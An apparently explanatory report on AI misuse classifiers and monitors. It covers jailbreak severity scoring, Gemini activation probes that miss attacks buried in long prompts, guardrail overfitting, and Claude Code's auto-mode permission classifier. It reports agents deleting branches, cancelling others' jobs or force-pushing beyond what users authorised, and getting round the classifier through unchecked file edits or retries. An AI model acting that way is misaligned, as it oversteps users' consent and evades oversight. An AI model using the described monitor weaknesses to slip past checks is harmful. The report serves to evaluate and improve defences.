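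The missing limits might, with invented numbers, require the classifier to block at least 99.9% of prohibited requests, at least 99% of high-risk ones, and at most 2% of benign ones, each with 95% confidence. A developer could support the first two limits with about 3,000 prohibited cases and 300 high-risk cases, if the classifier blocked all of them. For low-risk dual use, the developer might just publish the block rate so that customers can see the size of the margin.

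The labels also go out of date. A request to find a flaw counts as high-risk while no other widely available model can find it, and becomes low-risk once several can. If the developer doesn't relabel the test suite, the classifier will keep scoring higher for blocks that now only hinder defenders.

Amazon's finding is hard to place in these categories. Identifying flaws that other models can also identify is low-risk, and Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work. But the list classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Read literally, the list makes the exploit code a miss, even if the code did no harm. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the failure was, and a miss rate can't settle that disagreement because it counts every miss equally.

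Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is an attempt to rank such failures. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
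- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would be CJS-0.

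By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, because many other models could do the same tasks. Anthropic still retrained the classifier to block it and accepted more false positives. A scale that industry and government both used might have avoided this, and Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for such disputes.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools has a drawback, though. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, even though attackers can do more than before. The comparison is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less suitable for judging whether the total risk is acceptable.

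### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across the company's products. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

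The change involved retraining the classifier, not just moving a threshold. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules on allowed and blocked content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and used the revised rules to produce new training data.

Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, while retraining can reduce both. Rewriting the rules changes what counts as an error. At launch, Anthropic meant to block almost all biology, so the classifier was working as intended when it blocked a question about lab results. Under the new rules, that block is an error. The 85% figure combines all the changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

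An invented example shows how much this matters for safety. Suppose that the scores of harmless biology queries follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of harmful queries follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. With a threshold $t$, the two error rates are

$$\text{false positives} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{misses} = \Phi(t - d),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. Let the launch classifier block 90% of harmless queries, so that an 85% cut brings this down to 13.5%. The threshold then rises from $-1.28$ to $1.10$. If $d = 3$ and the classifier itself stays the same, the miss rate rises from about 0.001% to 2.9%. To make the same cut without any more misses, the developer would need a classifier that separates the two groups by 5.4 standard deviations instead of 3.

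An 85% fall in fallbacks could therefore come from a much better classifier or a much more permissive one, and readers can't tell which without a false negative rate. Anthropic did not publish one with the update. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean a miss rate of 0.1% or 10%. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology will miss very little in ordinary testing, so some rise in misses would not be surprising. Anthropic could show the size of any rise by running both versions on the same harmful queries, including jailbreak attempts, and publishing both miss rates with confidence intervals.

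Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. That is a reasonable case for launching with a wide margin. But Anthropic still needs evidence about what the classifier misses as the margin shrinks, because each step back towards normal use gives up some of the protection that justified the early release.

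### Fable 5.2 and the pause in new releases

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Checking applicants addresses a problem that better classifiers cannot fully solve. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may send the same request as a criminal, and the text alone may not reveal who wrote it. If the developer knows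 who sent the request, the probability of harm may be low enough to justify an answer.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause pushed back some launches. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this delay was mainly meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also moved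 dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

In June, Anthropic had dealt with imperfect classifiers by widening the margin and releasing the model anyway. A wider margin works for requests that score close to the boundary, but it causes more fallbacks. It does much less against a jailbreak that makes a clearly harmful request look safe, and attackers have more reason to look for such a jailbreak when the model is more capable. In his statement, Amodei does not specify whether the classifiers fell short on misses, false positives or resistance to jailbreaks. He also does not quantify the standard, so outsiders will have no way to check whether the classifiers have met it when releases resume.

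## Monitor thresholds on traffic the tests did not cover

Google's Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, but most test prompts are far shorter. When Google DeepMind built monitors to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, some designs that worked on short prompts missed nearly every attack placed inside a very long one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team dealt with this, and its findings informed the monitors that Google has since added to Gemini.

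### Why probes missed attacks in long prompts

The monitors are activation probes. Like the linear probe in Anthropic's cascade, they score text using the guarded model's own activations. They read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's input. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the prompt.

The simplest design scores every token and takes the average:

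$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$, $w$ holds the learned weights, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A 100-token request for an attack may fill a short prompt, but it makes up only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so the surrounding code affects the score far more than the request does. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that look relevant, but hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh the few that matter. The attention probe missed 88%.

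Using the highest token score instead of an average avoids the dilution but creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. Suppose that a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing a token above the threshold. If the scores were independent, the chance for a prompt of 900,000 tokens would be

$$1 - 0.99^{900} \approx 99.99\%.$$

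Real scores are not independent, so the increase should be smaller. Even so, one design that used the maximum score falsely flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones.

The team chose a compromise that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. A short attack can therefore raise an alarm wherever it appears, and a single odd token has less influence. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

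### Choosing a threshold on short prompts

The team trained its probes on one dataset, chose thresholds on a validation set (also called a calibration set), and kept several kinds of prompt for testing only.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
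| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | no | no | yes |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split. The ordinary prompts in the validation set have nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set are all about coding. This makes the test harder than a random split would, and closer to what happens when a developer sets a threshold before seeing how people will use the product.

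For each probe, the team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation sets:

$$\text{validation error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on set $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses. The rule weighs the errors against each other but does not guarantee a limit on any error rate.

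The team also used the validation error to choose among 100 versions of each probe, which differed only in their random starting values for training. This lowered the weighted error on the test sets by only 0.3 percentage points for the median design, and for one design the chosen version did worse than a typical one. By comparison, the typical versions of the best and simplest designs differed by 3.9 points. Short validation prompts were probably a poor guide to which version would do well on long ones, but the test results are still a fair check on the choice because the team didn't use them to make it.

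The team changed the weights once. It first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which reduced false positives but produced very high miss rates. The selected design missed 70% of the rewritten attacks under those weights and 42% under the final ones. Raising the weight is reasonable if the first one did not reflect what Google wanted, but it also changes which monitor looks best. The selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash under the first weights and lost to it under the final ones. The team could adjust the probe's threshold to suit each set of weights, whereas Flash returned only a verdict. Kramár and colleagues published both sets of results.

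### Error rates and cost

The table compares six probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify the same inputs. The last column is the weighted error over all the test sets, including some the table leaves out.

| Monitor | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long prompts | Misses, long attacks | Misses, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
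| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Selected window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
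| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The window probe solves most of the problem with long prompts. The published percentages are consistent with it missing seven of 231 long attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 6.1% for its miss rate. That range is wide, but the drop from a 99% miss rate is far too large to be luck. The probe is much weaker against attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to hide them in stories. It also falsely flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts, or 7,000 in every million, so it would be a poor basis for refusing requests by itself.

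To improve on this, the team combined the probe with Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score only leads to a second check. A two-threshold cascade costing about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone had a lower weighted error than Flash. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of prompts, and it rose when Flash judged more.

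Kramár and colleagues drew this cost curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter. That is probably true of the curve's shape, but the lowest point on a noisy curve tends to look better than it is, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. They also chose the window probe after seeing how all the designs did on the test sets, so its reported weighted error may be slightly too low.

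The intervals for probes show how much results would vary if the team trained another 100 versions, but they leave out the sampling error from a limited number of test prompts. The intervals for Flash show only that sampling error. A narrow interval for a probe therefore does not indicate whether 231 attacks are enough.

### A search through 2,500 designs

Google DeepMind also looked for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. One run started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The team scored them on validation data and on some long prompts, a kind of data it otherwise used only for testing.

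A search this large can find a lucky design as easily as a good one. In the earlier example with 200 harmful cases and a true miss rate of 5%, the best of fifty equally good candidates usually had about four misses. Again assuming independent results, the best of 2,500 would most often have one, for a measured miss rate of 0.5%. AlphaEvolve's later designs also build on earlier winners, so errors from one comparison can carry over into the next.

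Kramár and colleagues believe that lucky random starting values explain a large early drop in the validation error. The winning designs also improved less on the test sets than their validation scores had suggested. To reduce the noise, the team trained each candidate several times from different starting values. They also found a flaw in the scoring when they used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts for generating attacks. Some attacks were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring rule counted the missing response as a success. The team changed the rule to count it as a failure.

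The team retrained the best probe on the final training data and ran it on the test sets. Its weighted error was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe the search started from. The team also tried the design on the open model Gemma 2 with unrelated tasks, such as classifying news and judging ethical statements, and it did about as well as the best alternative.

The Gemma results make it unlikely that the design works only on Gemini's cyber data. But they can't show whether the search inflated the results on long prompts, because the ordinary attention probe did equally well on the Gemma tasks and still missed 88% of long attacks. The window probe is more reassuring, since people designed it without the search and it had nearly the same weighted error. A new set of long prompts, built from material other than code, would be a stronger test of both.

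### Recall against red-teamers and other classifiers

OpenAI monitors conversations about biology in two stages. A fast classifier finds these conversations, and a reasoning model then judges whether each answer is safe to show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, where the second stage decides which category of threat, if any, an answer belongs to. The first stage only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than recognising harmful intent, but if an attacker disguises the subject, the conversation may never reach the second stage.

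OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall for the biology safeguards as a whole. OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving new biological threats, shared them with outside parties, and then developed six proxy tasks to test its defences. In an early result, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used when attempting the tasks. This figure combines several layers, including any contribution from the activation classifiers that OpenAI had added to two of the three GPT-5.6 models, so it doesn't measure the recall of either stage of the monitor alone.

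These prompts came from people trying to complete a task, so they are a better guide to an attack than a list of blunt questions. But six tasks cover only a small part of biology, and OpenAI says it is still adding scenarios and prompts. The company expects an attacker to need repeated help with troubleshooting, so frequent refusals or bans would hinder the attack. If each prompt had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, three in a row would succeed only about 0.03% of the time. A reusable jailbreak removes that protection, because if it works on the first prompt, it will probably work on the next two.

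Anthropic's October 2026 self-assessment measures a monitor against a stronger classifier instead. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor catches 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The better result on high-priority conversations is encouraging, but both percentages measure agreement between two classifiers.

Suppose the stronger classifier finds only 80% of harmful conversations, and the monitor misses all the others. The monitor's true recall is then $0.80 \times 0.78$, or about 62%. True recall could also be higher than 78% if many of the conversations that only the stronger classifier flags are harmless. The measured false positive rate can be wrong too, because an alarm counted as false may have flagged a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed.

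Human labels would help, but labeling a random sample is inefficient when harm is rare. If ten conversations in a million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Reviewers can find more harmful conversations by sampling heavily from those with high or middling scores. They will still find few attacks that both classifiers score near zero, including any that use a successful new disguise.

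### Public prompts and new ones

Another worry is that developers of openly available refusal classifiers, often called guardrail models, may have trained them on the public test sets. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of these models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table shows the three most accurate models overall and the two whose accuracy dropped least on the new prompts.

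| Model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points | Accuracy on all harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

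The new set has 135 harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, while the public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless. This difference affects overall accuracy but doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because the published totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

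Young thinks overfitting to public benchmarks is a likely explanation, possibly because the test prompts were in the training data, but says the results cannot prove it. The change in ranking supports this view, since the best model on public prompts came fifth on new ones. In the ImageNet study by Recht and colleagues, by contrast, harder photographs lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed the ranking.

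The new prompts are also probably harder, since every model in the comparison did worse on them and they avoid the explicit language of many public prompts. One is a request for the process for accessing a company's vendor database, supposedly on behalf of a vendor. An employee might ask the same thing, so the text alone gives a guardrail little basis for blocking it. Young also wrote the prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but unrepresentative of attacks in general.

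The threshold may also account for some of the change in ranking. The two models with the smallest drops wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts, compared with about 9% for Qwen3Guard. A model that readily flags ordinary requests will catch some disguised attacks just because it flags so much. Even a guardrail that flagged prompts at random would show no drop. Young's recommendation to judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise therefore makes sense only if the guardrails being compared have similar false positive rates.

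Both explanations are probably partly right. To separate them, researchers could rewrite the harmful public requests in the new business and research styles, and write fresh requests in the blunt public style. If Qwen3Guard failed mainly on the disguised versions, difficulty would be the main cause. If it also failed on the fresh blunt requests, overfitting would be more likely.

### Retraining on the attacks that got through

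Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its guardrail whenever staff confirm that a new kind of threat has got past it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining. Three dealt with jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three with subjects the guardrail had not learned to block, such as help with gambling.

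Staff start a round by describing the threat and supplying at least 30 examples. Language models then produce about 4,000 labelled training cases, half of them harmless. The system keeps every case the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easier ones. It then trains a new version of the guardrail on the data from every round so far. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to Sangfor's staff.

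Sangfor learns of some new subjects from customer complaints, but it also searches for traffic unlike its training data. For each conversation, the system calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training cases. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of that average among the training cases, so nobody has to tune it. About 1% of familiar traffic would exceed the threshold, so the system groups similar conversations and alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 members. One careful attacker could therefore go unnoticed.

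A new version of the guardrail is ready to deploy if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real. If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates more data. In all other cases, the system trains the guardrail further, targeting its errors.

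Ming and colleagues set aside the examples that prompt each round of retraining before drawing that round's test set from real traffic, so no test case enters the material that the language models imitate. But people who share a jailbreak may send many nearly identical versions, and one could prompt the retraining while another ends up in the test set. Splitting the cases by date or by account would reduce this risk.

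The test sets also consist largely of cases the old guardrail got wrong, which partly explains its low starting score. On false claims about which country a territory belongs to, F1 rose from 22 to 99. But Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored only 21 on the same cases, which suggests that they were hard for other guardrails too. A bigger concern is that Sangfor appears to use the same sets to decide whether to deploy a version and to report its performance. Sangfor makes few attempts per round, which limits the chance that a version passes by luck, but it reuses the sets for earlier threats in every later round.

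Better evidence comes from three published jailbreak methods, for which Ming and colleagues assembled separate test sets of about 500 attacks each. The final version scored 94 on classical Chinese rewriting, 97 on role-play and 92 on requests disguised as symbolic logic. These sets contain no harmless cases, so every alarm is correct and F1 depends only on recall $r$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A score of 92 therefore means that the guardrail missed about 14% of the symbolic-logic attacks, 11% of the classical Chinese ones, and 6% of the role-play ones.

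## Autonomy limits in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a user's computer. A bad command can delete work or publish a password, so Claude Code at first asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August and is now the default on every plan.

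### Approval fatigue

Anthropic made the change because of approval fatigue, in which people who see many approval prompts stop reading them. The 93% approval rate doesn't prove this by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. By August the rate was 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this with how users responded to the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which they rejected. That suggests people read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

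Many users had got rid of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. A rule that approves every command starting with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found a sizable minority of users with that rule in its internal traffic.

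### From rules to classifier to person

| Treatment in auto mode | Actions |
|---|---|
| Blocked | anything that matches a "deny" rule |
| Allowed without a check | reading and searching files, editing most files in the project folder, commands that match a narrow "allow" rule |
| Sent to the classifier | other shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project folder, tasks handed to another agent |
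| Sent to the user | anything that matches an "ask" rule, the first read outside the project folder, actions after repeated blocks |

Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, gives the order of the checks. Claude Code first compares the action with the user's rules, but suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as the Python one. It then allows read-only actions and edits in the project folder, except edits to a few protected files. Anthropic exempted these edits because checking each one would slow down routine coding and users can review them afterwards in version control, software that records every change.

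Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model with written instructions. It works in two stages, like the cascades in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Neither stage has a numerical threshold. Anthropic makes the classifier stricter or looser by rewording its instructions, so each adjustment is a new candidate to test, like the fifty wordings in the earlier example.

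Some of the classifier's rules apply whatever the user wants, including the one against sending private data to outsiders. A user can override others by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's example in the configuration guide is force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise it, but "force-push this branch" does.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a list and picks one, the classifier can't check whose job it is. Anthropic tried including the missing text, but the classifier then did worse on real cases of overreach. When it was shown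 only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since restored a little context, such as a summary of a project's unsaved changes before a command that would discard them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again. Users can't change these two limits. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would take an average of 5,000 checked actions to produce twenty independent false alarms, so repeated blocks usually have some other cause. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier often lacks information about the user's systems.

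Letting the agent try again also gives it more chances to get a harmful action past the classifier. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting past, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will probably block a similar one. In March, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limits no longer cap the number of attempts in unattended runs.

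### The launch tests

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of cases:

| Cases | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | false positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. As in the earlier cascades, the second stage can't catch what the first missed. The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the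 classifier treated this as permission to force-push.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 8% to 30%. This result can support a claim that the classifier stops at least 70% of such actions, but Anthropic would need about 220 cases to measure a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points. The first-stage figure of 6.6% is harder to interpret because it doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

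Even that interval is too optimistic, because Anthropic also used the 52 cases as a calibration set, to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs to the classifier. The measured rate has a standard deviation of about five points, so choosing the best of even a few designs could make it look noticeably better than it is. The set also contains only overreach that somebody noticed. An employee had refused the action, or someone had flagged it later. The set leaves out overreach that looked routine to everyone, which is likely to be hard for a classifier to catch too.

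The interval for the synthetic set is much narrower, roughly 4% to 7%, but a developer generated those attempts. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks and arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how carefully people review actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

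The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, testers caught about 17%, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than a 97% approval rate, since every planted command deserved a refusal. (Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with, which would explain part of the decline.)

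Anthropic also published how the two sets of decisions overlapped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the classifier and a person had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. A person clicking through prompts therefore adds very little as a second check.

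The testers had no code of their own at risk, so someone working on a company's live database may well read more carefully than they did. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the classifier's known weakness is deciding what the user has authorised. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the 937 blocks would be weaker evidence if they were mostly repeats of a few. None of this is likely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points for inattentive users. But the study doesn't show that the classifier beats careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

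Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and those who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag.

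Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the cleanest test of a change to the classifier. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

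Anthropic reports a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, but this combines the held-out attacks with the ones it had used to make the changes. If the old miss rate on the held-out attacks was also 12%, the new one was about 8%:

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 0.078.$$

That is still an improvement on unseen attacks, but Anthropic does not report whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions.

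### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, divides 128 prompts equally among four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit they are, how many targets they might cover and how important the affected systems are. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" permits the agent to cancel only that user's job for that ticket, although other people's jobs have similar names.

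Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model checked each one against the list of permitted targets. A person reviewed 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
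| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 74% to 87%, compared with 8% to 30% for Anthropic's 52 cases, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The unchecked file edits explain the step from 70% to 81%. In some tasks, the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file or cancelling a job, so it edited the project file that listed the file or job. Auto mode allowed these edits without running the classifier on them. The test environment probably exaggerates this problem, because removing a line from a list in a project folder would not normally delete anything from cloud storage. But some teams keep the configuration of live systems in project files, as Ji and colleagues point out, and an unchecked edit there could do real damage.

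Most of the gap comes from the actions that the classifier did check. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other by design, which happens less often in everyday work. It counts an action as unsafe if it touches anything outside the permitted set, however minor the harm, while Anthropic's cases are ones that somebody objected to. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, which may be the only evidence of who owns a job. For these reasons, Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable.

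The tasks are plausible, though. Anthropic's own launch article describes an agent that deleted remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches", and another that picked the closest match after a request to "cancel my job". It gives both as examples of what auto mode would block. In AmPermBench, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions and 17 of 32 unsafe job cancellations. Overall, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. With one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance.

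Anthropic's August article doesn't mention AmPermBench, but the current documentation lists default rules that cover similar cases. For example, one blocks commands to a shared computing cluster if they affect more than the resource the user named. These rules may have lowered the miss rate since Ji and colleagues ran their tests in April. The classifier still doesn't check most edits in the project folder.

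Customers can change the limits too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Those changes make the system stricter, but customers can also loosen it, sometimes by accident. A customer's own list of block rules replaces the built-in list, including the rule on force-pushing, unless the new list contains a marker that keeps the defaults. Anthropic's error rates don't apply to a classifier with different rules, and few customers will have enough labelled cases to measure their own.

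### OpenAI's confirmations and approval settings

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and acts for the user, to decide for itself when to request confirmation. It should ask before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures weren't real. For critical actions, such as payments and high-stakes messages, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%.

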